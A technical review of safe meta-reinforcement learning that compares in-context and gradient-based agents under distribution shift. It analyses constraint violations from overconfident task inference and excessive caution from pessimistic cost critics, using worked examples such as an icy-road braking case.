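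SCARED's parameters stay fixed after training. In the grid world, it plays 50 episodes of at most 30 steps on each new map, and in the other environments it plays 20 episodes of at most 75 steps. Both come to at most 1,500 steps, the length of its context, so the agent can use its whole history on the task.

### The three baselines

Safe Algorithm Distillation (Safe AD) also adapts from context alone. Moeini and colleagues first ran PPO-Lagrangian, a safe learning algorithm that handles one task at a time, and recorded its progress from poor to competent performance. They then trained a Transformer to predict the next action in these recordings, hoping it would learn to imitate the improvement as well as the final behaviour. The network receives the remaining budget and a target for the return it should still earn.

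MAML with a cost penalty is ordinary MAML with a fixed multiple of the cost subtracted from the reward. SafeMeta is Xu and Zhu's method, and its guarantee depends on a starting policy that is safe on the new task. Both methods use gradients to update their parameters during the test, but their policies don't receive earlier episodes as input.

The training conditions in the grid world differed considerably.

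| Method | Training experience | History available to the policy | Change on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCARED | About 1 million steps | 1,500 steps | Context only |
| Safe AD | About 4 million steps, including the recordings | 100 steps | Context only |
| SafeMeta and MAML with penalty | 15,000 rounds of 20 tasks | None from earlier episodes | Gradient updates |

### Results with moved goals and obstacles

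The real shift, from the centre to the edge, occurs in the grid world SafeDarkRoom and its continuous counterpart SafeDarkMujoco, which has two simulated robots, Point and Car. Moeini and colleagues tested 100 budgets per environment, between 1 and 10 in the grid world and between 10 and 50 for the robots.

SCARED's return rose and its cost fell over the episodes in all three cases. Safe AD showed the same pattern in the grid, but adapted more slowly and less strongly. With the Point and Car robots, its return rose but its cost did not fall. Neither MAML with a penalty nor SafeMeta learned to behave safely on the shifted maps.

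Mean cost can hide individual violations, so Moeini and colleagues also recorded the highest episode cost of the whole run for each budget. A single bad early episode would have raised this maximum, but SCARED's followed the budget closely, and they report that nearly all its episodes stayed within the limit. However, the plots average over tasks, so SCARED may have done worse on some maps than the average suggests. The paper contains no violation rates and no table of returns or costs.

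About 30% of the cells in the grid hold obstacles, so an agent that landed on cells at random would collide about nine times in a full 30-step episode. A budget of 10 would hardly restrict such an agent, while a budget of 1 or 2 would require it to avoid most of those collisions. SCARED earned more as the budget grew, which means it used the extra allowance. Safe AD's return in the grid tended to fall as its budget grew, and the two gradient-based methods behaved much the same at every budget.

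These results suggest that violations are not inevitable on a shifted task, but they cover a favourable kind of shift. The agent's moves have the same effects as in training, every collision produces an immediate cost signal, and all the test budgets lie within the training range. An agent that has learned to remember where it collided and avoid those places can do so on any map.

The direction of the shift may also have helped, because the agent starts in the centre, where shifted maps have fewer obstacles than training maps. Its first moves are therefore safer than those it practised, and the danger comes later, when it has some experience of the map. Training on crowded rims and testing on crowded centres would be a harder test of early safety, because the agent would start among obstacles where it had learned to expect open floor.

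There is no control condition either, because the main curves don't show how the same agents did on new maps with crowded centres. The curves show that SCARED did better than the baselines on shifted maps, but not how much performance or safety each method lost because of the shift.

### Results with held-out velocities

The HalfCheetah and Ant tasks are in-distribution but unseen, because their target velocities were held out of training. SCARED again increased its return and reduced its cost. Safe AD failed on both robots, and on Ant its cost rose and its return fell as it gained experience.

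Kwon and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later gave more detail on this version of Safe AD. Its return stayed below zero in every episode on HalfCheetah and Ant, and it rarely reached the goal in the Car navigation task. The HalfCheetah and Ant tasks came from its training distribution, so the negative returns show that it had not learned the basic task. Its rising cost on Ant is therefore evidence of a poor agent and cannot be caused by distribution shift. Safe AD did best in the grid, where the maps had shifted, so the difficulty of controlling the robot and the quality of the training data seem to have mattered more than whether the task was in distribution.

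SafeMeta earned higher returns in the velocity tasks but did not reduce its violations, even though it updated its parameters. Kwon and colleagues give approximate figures from a preliminary study with a different protocol. SafeMeta's return stayed near 210 at a mean cost of about 2.5, while MAML with a penalty had a negative return at a cost below 1. Both curves were flat over the episodes.

The budgets in Moeini and colleagues' velocity tests were spread evenly from 0 to 5. If the preliminary figures carry over, an agent that always incurs a constraint cost of 2.5 would exceed the budgets below 2.5 and leave part of those above it unused. MAML with a penalty would stay within most of the budgets but accomplish nothing.

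### Is missing history the cause?

Moeini and colleagues conclude that parameter updates are not enough to keep an agent safe during exploration if it lacks a history that spans episodes. Part of their evidence supports the idea that history matters. The agent struggled when they cut SCARED's context in the grid from 1,500 steps to 150 (five full episodes). The comparison is clean because the method and task stayed the same.

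The comparison with SafeMeta and MAML is much less controlled. SCARED is a Transformer that receives the remaining budget, whereas the gradient-based methods used networks with three hidden layers and 205,510 parameters. The paper describes this size as comparable to SCARED's, but elsewhere gives SCARED about 6 million parameters, nearly thirty times as many. The layer sizes it lists for SCARED fit the smaller figure better, since four Transformer layers of width 64 normally have about 200,000 weights. If the larger figure is right, the methods also differ in network size.

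The settings of the gradient-based methods may explain some of their behaviour too. The listed penalty weight is 1.0. If MAML's penalty is linear in cost, its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] - 1.0 \cdot \big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[G_c] - \delta\big),$$

and the budget $\delta$ is only a constant that disappears from the gradient. Such an agent cannot respond to a new budget, with or without a history. In the grid, where the goal is worth 1 and each collision costs 1, a trip to the goal pays only if the agent expects less than one collision on the way.

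The same list of settings limits each policy update to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality,

$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

one such update changes the action probabilities by at most about 0.022 on average, and ten updates by at most about 0.22. If the limit also applied during testing, these agents could not have reacted strongly to early collisions, no matter how informative the collisions were.

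Too little training is a less likely explanation. Moeini and colleagues report that they tuned the baselines and trained every method to convergence. The smallest batch size for the gradient-based methods is 500. If that means 500 environment steps per task, the 15,000 rounds of 20 tasks add up to at least 150 million steps, compared with about 1 million for SCARED. The 150 million figure is an estimate because the paper gives total steps only for SCARED and Safe AD in the grid.

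Li and colleagues also had trouble with optimisation-based methods. They left SafeMeta and two others out of their comparison because they could not get satisfactory performance within their interaction budget, and they suggest that the methods may need too much data. This is weak evidence, since they published no figures for the failed attempts and their test tasks were in distribution.

Li and colleagues' main experiment shows that an agent with a history of the current task can still violate the constraint. A simulated HalfCheetah had to match a target speed between 0 and 3 without exceeding 1.5, so about half the targets conflicted with the limit. The agents trained on 100 targets and were tested on 30 others. PEARL-Lagrangian summarised its experience of the current task in a learned belief and used a Lagrange multiplier to limit expected cost. It violated the limit less often than plain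 PEARL but did not come close to zero violations. Li and colleagues' own agent used the same type of belief but trained with a learned estimate of the probability of staying safe, and its violations were close to zero.

Safe AD's results suggest the same conclusion, although its context covered only about three full episodes (100 steps in the grid and 200 elsewhere). Longer contexts made it perform worse in the grid. Its recordings also matched the test poorly. The grid recordings came from runs with cost limits of 0, 2.5 and 5, while test budgets went up to 10. In the other environments, every recording came from a run with a limit of 0, although the Point and Car tests allowed costs of 10 to 50. The recordings included high-cost episodes from early in learning, but none in which a competent agent deliberately used a large budget.

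The return targets used in the tests also did not match the recordings. The target rose with the budget, so a budget of 5 in the grid came with a target of 0.5. No recording contained that return, because an episode in the grid earns either 0 or 1. Safe AD did worse with smaller data sets, and with 5% of the recordings it behaved randomly on shifted maps. When Kwon and colleagues later retrained it on recordings from a program designed to search within a budget, its return rose and its cost fell over successive episodes in the grid and both navigation tasks. The original failure was therefore due at least partly to the original data.

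*Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Daaboul, Kuhm and colleagues, 2024) offers a better-matched gradient-based baseline, which Moeini and colleagues did not include. It builds constraints into MAML itself, using a safe learning algorithm to adapt the policy to each task and a critic shared by all tasks to help keep the starting parameters safe. Moeini and colleagues also did not isolate the effect of history, either by giving SafeMeta a context that spans episodes or by erasing SCARED's context after every episode and letting it update its parameters instead. SCARED beat two particular gradient-based agents, but the broader conclusion about parameter updates goes further than this evidence.

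### Earlier experiments with changed dynamics

An older result also speaks against the broader conclusion. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, used gradient updates to transfer knowledge about safety to robots with changed dynamics, and reduced violations by up to half. Their method learns a safety critic, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation,

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,t}\, C(S_t) \,\Big|\, S_0 = s, A_0 = a\Big],$$

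where $C$ is 1 in a violating state and 0 elsewhere, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ gives later violations less weight. A violation ends the episode, so the sum has at most one non-zero term.

The method has three phases. It first trains the critic on recordings from several environments, using MAML so that a few gradient steps can adapt it. It then adapts the critic to the new environment with a small set of recordings made there. Finally, the agent learns its task in the new environment, and a separate recovery policy takes over whenever the estimated risk of an action is too high. The critic and the recovery policy continue to learn during this phase.

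Luo and colleagues tested the method in five simulated domains. The clearest gains came with a HalfCheetah and an Ant that had lost power in one joint. In two simple navigation tasks, a critic trained on all the recordings together, without meta-learning, did nearly as well. Luo and colleagues suspect that the safe behaviours there hardly depended on the dynamics. The fifth domain, balancing a pole on a cart, was the most obvious example of extrapolation, because the training poles had lengths between 0.4 and 0.8 and the test pole had a length of 1. The method performed about as well as the alternatives there.

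In the HalfCheetah recordings, every failed joint had lost all power, but in another test the failed joints kept between 50% and 95% of it. The meta-trained critic led to fewer violations and better task performance than the critic trained on all the data together. Luo and colleagues describe this dynamics shift as out of distribution, and no training robot had a partially working joint. But partial power lies between no power and full power, so the critic may have been able to interpolate.

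Though comparatively small, the recordings from the new environment contained about 2,400 violations in 40,000 steps for HalfCheetah and about 11,200 violations for Ant. The reported reduction covers only the final phase and excludes these earlier violations. Performance held up with a quarter of the HalfCheetah recordings, or 10,000 steps, but declined with an eighth. The method suits robots that can be damaged at little cost before deployment or that already have an accident log. It is much less useful when even one violation on the new task is unacceptable.

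Still, the experiment shows that parameter updates can carry safety knowledge into a changed environment, given enough relevant data. The policy did not take a record of past episodes as input, but the learning algorithm stored past experience and reused it for later updates. This suggests that an agent needs to retain what it learns about danger across episodes, and that a context is one way to do so.

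Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, describe an agent that infers from recent data how its actions currently affect the world. It plans by sampling possible trajectories, taking account of its uncertainty, and checking them against the safety constraints. Unsafe events are rare in the data, so the training procedure samples them more often, and the designers add constraints based on domain knowledge. Chen and colleagues report significantly better safety and robustness than existing baselines in simulated environments with changing disturbances. It is hard to credit this gain to adaptation alone, because the hand-written constraints can remain valid in conditions absent from the training data. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the method among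 the closest earlier work.

### The missing measurement of distance

Few experiments vary how far the test tasks lie from the training tasks. Moeini and colleagues used one shift strength, $\alpha = 0.5$, in all their centre-to-edge tests. Luo and colleagues tried two kinds of joint failure but did not increase the difference from the training tasks step by step. It is therefore unknown whether violations grow gradually with distance or stay low up to some point and then jump.

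The dark room would make this easy to study. The probability of placing an obstacle or goal on a cell at distance $d$ from the centre can be written as proportional to $e^{\beta d}$, where $\beta = -0.5$ gives the training distribution, $\beta = 0.5$ gives the existing test distribution, and $\beta = 0$ gives a uniform one. For a single obstacle, the total variation distance from the training distribution is about 0.27 at $\beta = 0$ and about 0.49 at $\beta = 0.5$. A study could test one trained agent at several values of $\beta$, including some above 0.5, and report the violation rate and excess cost at each. The result at $\beta = -0.5$ would also supply the missing control condition.

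## Overconfident inference about the task

Several agents in these experiments exceeded their budgets on shifted tasks, but nobody recorded what the agents had inferred about those tasks. One possible explanation is that the agent mistakes the new task for a training task, becomes sure of it, and chooses actions that would be safe in the training task. Probability theory shows precisely how this can happen to an ideal agent. It is harder to establish whether trained networks fail in the same way.

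### Zero probability stays zero

Each Bayesian update multiplies a task's probability by the probability of the latest observation under that task, then normalizes, so a task that starts with zero probability always has zero probability. If meta-training has made the agent's prior equal to the training distribution, the agent can never infer a task outside that distribution's support.

The belief still moves, however. For two training tasks $z$ and $z'$ the rescaling cancels, and the log-odds are a running sum:

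$$\ln\frac{b_t(z)}{b_t(z')} = \ln\frac{b_0(z)}{b_0(z')} + \sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln\frac{O_z(o_i)}{O_{z'}(o_i)}.$$

(The formula leaves out states and actions for brevity.) If the observations come from a true task with distribution $O_*$, each one adds on average

$$\mathrm{KL}(O_* \,\|\, O_{z'}) - \mathrm{KL}(O_* \,\|\, O_z).$$

The odds drift toward whichever training task has the smaller Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, even if both predict badly. Robert Berk proved a general version in 1966, showing that when none of the candidate models is correct, the belief concentrates, under fairly mild conditions, on the candidates closest to the truth in this sense. His result assumes independent observations, but an agent's actions affect what it observes. For example, a car that never brakes hard gets little information about its brakes. "Closest" here therefore means closest on the states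 and actions the agent actually tries.

### Braking on an icy road

Suppose an agent has learned to drive on two kinds of road. Full braking slows the car by 8 m/s² on one and by 6 m/s² on the other, and the agent starts with a belief of 50% in each. The test road is icy and allows only 2 m/s². The agent tests the brakes briefly several times, and each test gives a reading with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4. A reading $y$ changes the log-odds for "6" over "8" by

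$$\frac{(y-8)^2 - (y-6)^2}{2 \cdot 4^2} = \frac{7-y}{8}.$$

The average reading on ice is 2, so the log-odds grow by 0.625 per reading. A 99% belief corresponds to log-odds of about 4.6, which the agent reaches on average after eight readings. Noise makes some runs slower, but after sixteen readings more than 99% of runs have passed that level.

The car travels at 12 m/s. Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration, so it needs 9 m on the first training road, 12 m on the second and 36 m on ice.

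| Readings | Belief in "6" | Entropy of belief (bits) | Expected stopping distance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 10.5 m | 25.5 m |
| 4 | 92% | 0.39 | 11.8 m | 24.2 m |
| 8 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 12.0 m | 24.0 m |
| 16 | 99.995% | 0.001 | 12.0 m | 24.0 m |

The entropy of the belief, which measures how widely it spreads over the tasks, falls almost to zero while the error barely changes. An agent that begins to brake 12 m before an obstacle hits it at 9.8 m/s.

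False confidence also builds faster than justified confidence. On a road that really allows 6 m/s², the average reading adds only 0.125 to the log-odds, so the agent needs about 37 readings to be 99% sure. On ice, where that confidence is false, it needs eight. A better sensor makes the problem worse, because with a noise level of 1 instead of 4, a typical reading on ice adds 10 to the log-odds, enough to convince the agent at once.

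Eight readings average about 2, nearly three standard errors below 6, so neither training road fits well. But Bayes' rule only compares the tasks with each other, and rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1 discards how badly they all fit. To notice that the road is unfamiliar, an agent has to check separately how well each task fits the readings.

### Safety computed from the wrong belief

The safe method of Li and colleagues depends directly on the task belief, which makes the effect of a wrong belief easy to trace. For a physical state $s$, a belief $b$ and an action $a$, they define a safety value under policy $\pi$,

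$$Q^\pi(s,b,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{\infty} g_t \,\Big|\, s, b, a\Big],$$

where $g_t$ is 1 if the agent is in a safe state at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. A single unsafe state makes the whole product zero, so the value is the probability that the agent never enters one. The calculation treats the true task as a random draw from $b$.

The value obeys a recursion:

$$Q^\pi(s,b,a) = g(s)\sum_{o}\Big[\sum_z b(z)\,O_z(o \mid s,a)\Big]\,V^\pi(s',b').$$

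Here $g(s)$ is 1 if the current state is safe. The observation $o$ includes the next state $s'$, and Bayes' rule turns $b$ into the new belief $b'$. $V^\pi$ averages $Q^\pi$ over the policy's next action. If the current state is safe, the chance of staying safe is the average of the chances of staying safe after each possible observation. Choosing the safest action at every step gives the highest value any policy can reach.

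In practice, Li and colleagues use an encoder's output as the belief and train a safety critic to estimate the value. They also train a second policy whose only objective is to stay safe. When the critic's value for a proposed action falls below $1-\varepsilon$, this safety policy chooses the action instead. To keep training stable, the critic learns a discounted version of the value, which is the probability of avoiding unsafe states in an episode that may end at random after each step.

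Li and colleagues also had HalfCheetah run forward or backward as fast as possible without exceeding a speed of 6. Violations were again near zero, but the task family contained only those two directions. This experiment and the target-speed experiment, with three training runs each, therefore support the method on tasks that its belief can represent, but don't show how it behaves on other tasks.

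On a task outside the support, the inner sum over $z$ fails because the true task has $b(z)=0$, so its observation probabilities never enter the average. For example, when the car is moving at 12 m/s on ice, 30 m from an obstacle, the safety value of driving on is 1, because on both training roads the car could wait a little before braking and still stop in time. The true probability of avoiding a crash is 0, because the last safe braking point was 36 m from the obstacle. This calculation has no approximation error, and more readings of the same kind would not change the answer.

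Bayes' rule can also become undefined. Li and colleagues assume that the task and state determine the reward and the safety signal exactly. An unfamiliar task may then produce an observation that is impossible under every task in the belief, which makes the denominator of the rule zero. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) allows any belief in such a case, for instance a return to the prior. A program that applied the rule exactly could detect the zero denominator, but a trained encoder outputs some vector for any input, so the failure may go unnoticed.

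### How much a wrong prior costs

The car's failure depends on its prior giving ice a probability of exactly zero. Suppose its designers instead give ice a prior of 0.1% and divide the rest between the training roads. With average readings, the car's belief in ice passes 1% after four brake tests, reaches nearly 10% after eight and passes 99% after 22. A filter that requires a 99% chance of safety would start to keep the longer braking distance after four tests. The condition that the prior give the truth a positive probability is informally called "grain of truth".

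Simchowitz and colleagues point out that this condition says little about short tasks, where the agent may have no time to correct its prior. They study an agent that makes $H$ choices and uses Thompson sampling, which means that before each choice it draws one task at random from its belief and takes the best action for that task. Let $P$ be the true distribution of tasks, $P'$ the agent's prior, and $B$ the largest possible gap between the mean rewards of two actions. The expected total reward under the wrong prior then differs from that under the right one by at most

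$$2H^2 \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P') \cdot B.$$

The bound grows with the square of $H$ because both the probability that the histories under the two priors differ and the loss once they do can grow with $H$. At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with an average probability of at most $2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,P')$, so over $H$ steps the histories differ with probability at most $2H \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P')$. Once they differ, the agent can lose up to $B$ at every step. With ten choices, $B=1$ and a distance of 0.01, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 10. With 100 choices, the bound is 200, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of 100. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss is within a constant factor of the bound, so the worst-case loss does grow quadratically.

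Their theorem concerns reward, but the step about differing histories also applies to cost. If every history has a cost of at most $C$, the wrong prior adds at most $2H \cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,P') \cdot C$ to the expected cost. This assumes that the agent's action probabilities change gradually with its belief. A safety filter with a sharp threshold violates this assumption, since a tiny change in belief can switch the action. The bound is uninformative for the shifted dark-room maps, because the total variation distance between their distribution and the training distribution is nearly 1.

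Later papers add that a longer task does not always correct a bad prior. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) gives an example with safe actions that give a reward half the time and risky actions that may give one three quarters of the time. In a task of $T$ periods, the agent's prior gives each risky action only a $1/T^2$ chance of being that good. A Thompson-sampling agent with ten actions and 1,000 periods then has at most a 1% chance of ever trying a risky one. When a risky action is in fact better, the agent loses a quarter of a unit of reward per period on average, however long the task lasts. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) explains that the usual long-run guarantees assume a diffuse prior, which ensures that the agent tries every action often enough.

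These examples are consistent with the grain-of-truth argument, because the prior probability of the truth shrinks as the horizon grows. They also show that evidence corrects an agent's belief only if the agent's actions produce that evidence. An agent that wrongly believes an action is safe will try it and, if it survives, learn from the harm, but an agent that wrongly believes an action is dangerous may avoid it and never discover the mistake.

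### Trained networks and the Bayesian ideal

A neural network does not necessarily apply Bayes' rule, so the braking example needs experimental support. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compared recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, with exact Bayesian solutions. The comparison covered ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the tosses of a biased coin, and four tasks with a choice between two uncertain payoffs, all in episodes of 20 steps. After meta-training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayesian solutions.

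Mikulik and colleagues also trained a small network to translate the internal states of one agent into those of the other, then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. The Bayesian agent could closely reproduce the trained network's computation. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the trained network stored details that the Bayesian agent discards, such as the order of the coin tosses.

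This is good evidence that meta-training can produce something close to Bayesian inference, but only for small problems with known solutions. Mikulik and colleagues say the result holds only if the network can represent the optimal policy and training converges to it. They also drew the test tasks from the training distribution. A network can match the optimal policy on the histories that training produces and still behave differently on others.

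How well the result applies to the icy road depends on the sensor's noise level. With a noise level of 4, about one training episode in 850 contains eight readings that average 2 or less, nearly always on the road that allows 6 m/s². A network with enough training has been trained on such histories and learned to output 6, so it should make the predicted mistake. With a noise level of 1, such readings almost never occur in training, so the network's output on ice can't be predicted.

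Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, describe a related weakness of Bayes-optimality itself. They distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. A Bayes-optimal agent ignores the difference and acts in a new situation as if it knew the probabilities. One alternative is to keep several priors and judge each action by the most pessimistic of them. But Grau-Moya and colleagues note that the priors converge on the best available model as data accumulate, and the pessimism disappears. The same would happen on the icy road if every prior excluded a deceleration of 2.

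### Tests on tasks outside the support

The most relevant experiment on trained networks measures return, not cost. *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tests three methods on tasks that had zero probability in training: MAML, the belief-based VariBAD, and RL², a recurrent network that adapts from its history alone. In one environment, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and must find a goal on the edge. Training goals lie in one quarter of the edge and test goals in another. In a second environment, HalfCheetah must run at a target speed from an interval not used in training.

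Xiong and colleagues scored each agent by

$$\frac{R_{\text{adapted}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}{R_{\text{scratch}} - R_{\text{untrained}}},$$

where $R_{\text{adapted}}$ is the meta-trained agent's return after adaptation, $R_{\text{scratch}}$ is the return of an agent trained only on the test task, and $R_{\text{untrained}}$ is the return of a network with random parameters. A score of 1 means that the agent matches the specialist, and a negative score means that it does worse than no training at all. The averages over pairs of training and test ranges were as follows.

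| Method | Navigation, reward at every distance | Navigation, reward only near goal | HalfCheetah speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL², fixed parameters | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| VariBAD, fixed parameters | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| RL², updated | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| VariBAD, updated | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

With fixed parameters, the two history-based methods failed almost completely. In the first column, they did worse than untrained networks even though the reward was the negative distance to the goal, which gave them information about the goal's location at every step. Updating all parameters on the test task recovered much of the lost performance, but it took between 2 and 5 million further steps in these environments, far too many for a robot that must stay within a cost budget from the first episode.

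A VariBAD agent trained on goals to the left kept following a fixed path to the left when the goal was on the right. This behavior is consistent with an overconfident inference that the task was a training task, but does not prove it. The encoder may have inferred the wrong task, or it may have produced an unusual vector that the policy could not interpret. Xiong and colleagues name both possibilities but did not determine which caused the behavior.

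Familiar tasks can also produce unfamiliar histories. *Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from recordings alone. In its example there are $v$ tasks and $v$ actions, and action $i$ earns a reward only in task $i$. An expert who knew the task made each recording, so every recorded action succeeds. On a new task, the agent has to guess, and its first failure is unlike anything in the recordings. With ten tasks and ten attempts, the recordings suggest a total reward of 10, while the best possible agent averages 5.5.

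Wang and colleagues let the agent ignore unfamiliar episodes and try other hypotheses until one fits. This makes sense when test tasks come from the training distribution, as theirs do. On a task outside that distribution's support, perhaps no hypothesis will fit, and the ignored episodes may be the ones a safe agent needs to identify the danger.

### Identifying a task or learning one

A more optimistic hypothesis is that an in-context agent runs a learning algorithm as it processes its context. Moeini and colleagues cite theoretical support for this. Such an algorithm would have no list of known tasks, so on the icy road an agent could average its readings and arrive at about 2.

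Training on two roads gives the agent little reason to average its readings. The average of eight readings has a standard error of 1.4 m/s², while a constant guess of 7 m/s² is never off by more than 1 m/s² on the training roads, so training rewards the agent for relying on the narrow range. If the training roads covered everything from 1 to 9 m/s², averaging would beat any constant guess, but a road with 2 m/s² would then be an ordinary training task. Varied training therefore encourages general methods partly by leaving fewer tasks outside the support.

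SCARED's success on shifted maps fits the optimistic account but does not rule out the Bayesian one. An ideal Bayesian agent with the training distribution as its prior would also cope with those maps, since each has a positive prior probability. It would at first underestimate the danger in the outer cells, each of which would hold an obstacle about 16% of the time on training maps and 43% of the time on test maps if obstacles were placed independently. But every map has 25 obstacles, so each free cell the agent finds near the centre raises the probability of obstacles elsewhere. The agent would also learn the location of an obstacle from each collision.

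The two accounts predict different behavior on a task that could not have occurred in training. For example, one could swap the dark room's controls so that the command for left moves the agent right. An agent that only identifies training tasks has no hypothesis that fits, whereas a general learner should gradually discover the swap. The fixed-parameter results of Xiong and colleagues are evidence against general learning in recurrent networks trained on narrow families of tasks, but they do not settle the question for Transformers with longer contexts and more varied training.

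### Demonstrated and inferred causes

Overconfident inference is still only an inferred cause of constraint violations on OOD tasks. Mathematically, it would produce violations in an agent that applied Bayes' rule with the training distribution as its prior. But none of these studies measured a trained agent's task belief and constraint cost together on a task outside that distribution's support.

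Some experiments provide more direct evidence for other causes. Xiong and colleagues found that when the reward appeared only near the goal, MAML's gradients stayed at zero throughout adaptation because the agent never explored far enough to receive a reward. MAML keeps no belief about the task, so poor exploration can make an agent search in the wrong place even when it holds no false belief. Unsuitable recordings contributed to Safe AD's failures. PEARL-Lagrangian's violations on in-distribution tasks seem to come from how it handled the constraint, since Li and colleagues' agent used the same type of belief and largely avoided such violations.

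Errors in cost prediction may also explain constraint violations. A cost or safety critic is also a network trained on the training tasks. If it underestimates the cost of an unfamiliar situation, the agent can break its limit even when its belief about the task is correct. The agent's behavior then looks the same as it would under overconfident inference.

An agent with a separate encoder, such as PEARL, would allow a direct test of whether faulty inference causes the violations. On a task outside the training support, an experimenter could search for the task vector that gives the fixed policy the lowest cost at an acceptable return, then use it in place of the encoder's output. If the violations disappeared, the encoder's inference had caused them. If they persisted, the policy could not handle the task even with the best vector found, and comparing the critic's predictions with the actual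 costs would show whether the critic contributed. SCARED has no separate task vector, so this test would not work on it.

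## Excessive caution on unfamiliar tasks

A cost critic that underestimates an unfamiliar danger leads to violations, while one that overestimates it leads to low costs. An agent that never moved would therefore look successful in an experiment that reports only violations. Low cost combined with low return does not establish excessive caution either, because an agent can stand still for other reasons.

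### Three agents that stand still

An excessively cautious agent gives up return that was available within the budget to a policy with the same information. This last condition rules out an unfair comparison. On many dark-room maps, some fixed sequence of moves leads to the goal without a collision, but an agent without a map could find it only by luck. A fair comparison averages over the tasks that the agent cannot yet tell apart. Let $q$ be a probability distribution over those tasks, $J_z(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ on task $z$, and $\Pi_\delta$ the set of policies that receive the same inputs as the agent and meet the budget under $q$. The agent's shortfall is

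$$\Delta = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_\delta} \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[J_z(\pi')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[J_z(\pi)\big].$$

An agent that never learned the task also has a positive shortfall. An agent gives up return only if it could earn more but holds back because of cost. An experimenter can check this in simulation by removing cost from the agent's decisions, for instance by setting its cost predictions to zero, and seeing whether its return rises.

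Suppose three agents stand still in the dark room.

| Agent | Could a policy within budget earn more? | Does the agent earn more once it ignores cost? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned to move; budget 5 | Yes | No | Failure to learn |
| Predicts a cost of 8 for every route; budget 5 | Yes | Yes | Excessive caution |
| Predicts cost correctly; budget 0 | No | Yes | Justified caution |

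The agent with a budget of zero is right to stay put even if a free path exists, because it can't see that path. Any untested cell may hold an obstacle, so every move has a positive expected cost.

On an OOD task, the choice of $q$ is a matter of judgement. If the experimenter uses the test distribution, the reference policy has information that the agent could not have had, namely that obstacles crowd the rim. Under the training distribution, the task may have probability zero. A practical alternative is to run another agent with the same inputs and training tasks. If it earns more reward within the budget, the difference is evidence of a shortfall. The hand-designed program that Kwon and colleagues used as a teacher is a good candidate because it has no access to the goal or the hazards and acts only on what the trained agent also observes.

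### Pessimistic estimates and lasting penalties

Some agents overestimate danger by design. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) trains several cost critics and uses the highest prediction to reduce the risk of underestimating future cost. The highest of several noisy predictions is too high on average, even if each critic is right on average. With five critics whose errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the excess averages about $1.16\sigma$.

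Suppose a route's true cost is 3 and the budget is 5. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 on a familiar task, the highest prediction averages 3.6, which is within budget. If the critics disagree more on an unfamiliar task and $\sigma$ is 2, the highest prediction averages 5.3, which is over budget. The agent may not move at all if every route looks over budget and standing still appears to have zero cost. Real critics learn from the same data, so their errors are correlated and the effect is smaller than in this example. For the same reason, they may all underestimate a new danger, and then using the highest prediction offers little protection.

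Early violations can also leave an agent with a penalty that outlasts the danger. A-Lag, the method of Kwon and colleagues that makes actions with high predicted cost less likely, updates the strength of its penalty after each episode:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k + \eta\, \frac{G_c(\tau_k) - \delta}{B_{\max}},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size and $B_{\max}$ is the largest budget in the environment's range. The method also keeps $\lambda$ between zero and a fixed maximum. The update is lopsided, because an episode can exceed its budget by a large amount but can't come in under it by more than $\delta$. With a budget of 2, an episode that costs 12 raises the penalty by 10 units of $\eta/B_{\max}$. An episode without any cost lowers it by only 2, so it takes five of them to undo the increase, or ten episodes at a cost of 1 each. With a budget of zero, the penalty can never fall during the deployment.

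A high penalty does little harm if the agent predicts costs only for dangerous moves, because it can still make the others freely. If it predicts some cost for every move, a high penalty encourages it to stand still. This caution is excessive when early collisions have already shown the agent where the obstacles are.

Training a policy to be safe on every task in a family also makes it cautious, because it must suit the harshest task. For example, Ni and Kamgarpour's safe starting policy takes the long route through their gridworld even when there is no noise. This is reasonable in the first episode, when the agent does not know the noise level. The caution would become excessive if the agent kept taking this route after many moves had gone exactly as intended. Their algorithm can avoid this because it tries better policies as it gathers evidence.

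### An untested shortcut

An agent may also avoid the observation that would correct its belief. Suppose a delivery robot knows a slow, safe route and could also take a shortcut, which it believes is hazardous with probability 0.2. A hazardous shortcut has a cost of 10 and no benefit, while a safe one has no cost and adds 1 to the return each time. A single try reveals which it is. The robot has a cost budget of 1 and will spend five episodes on the task.

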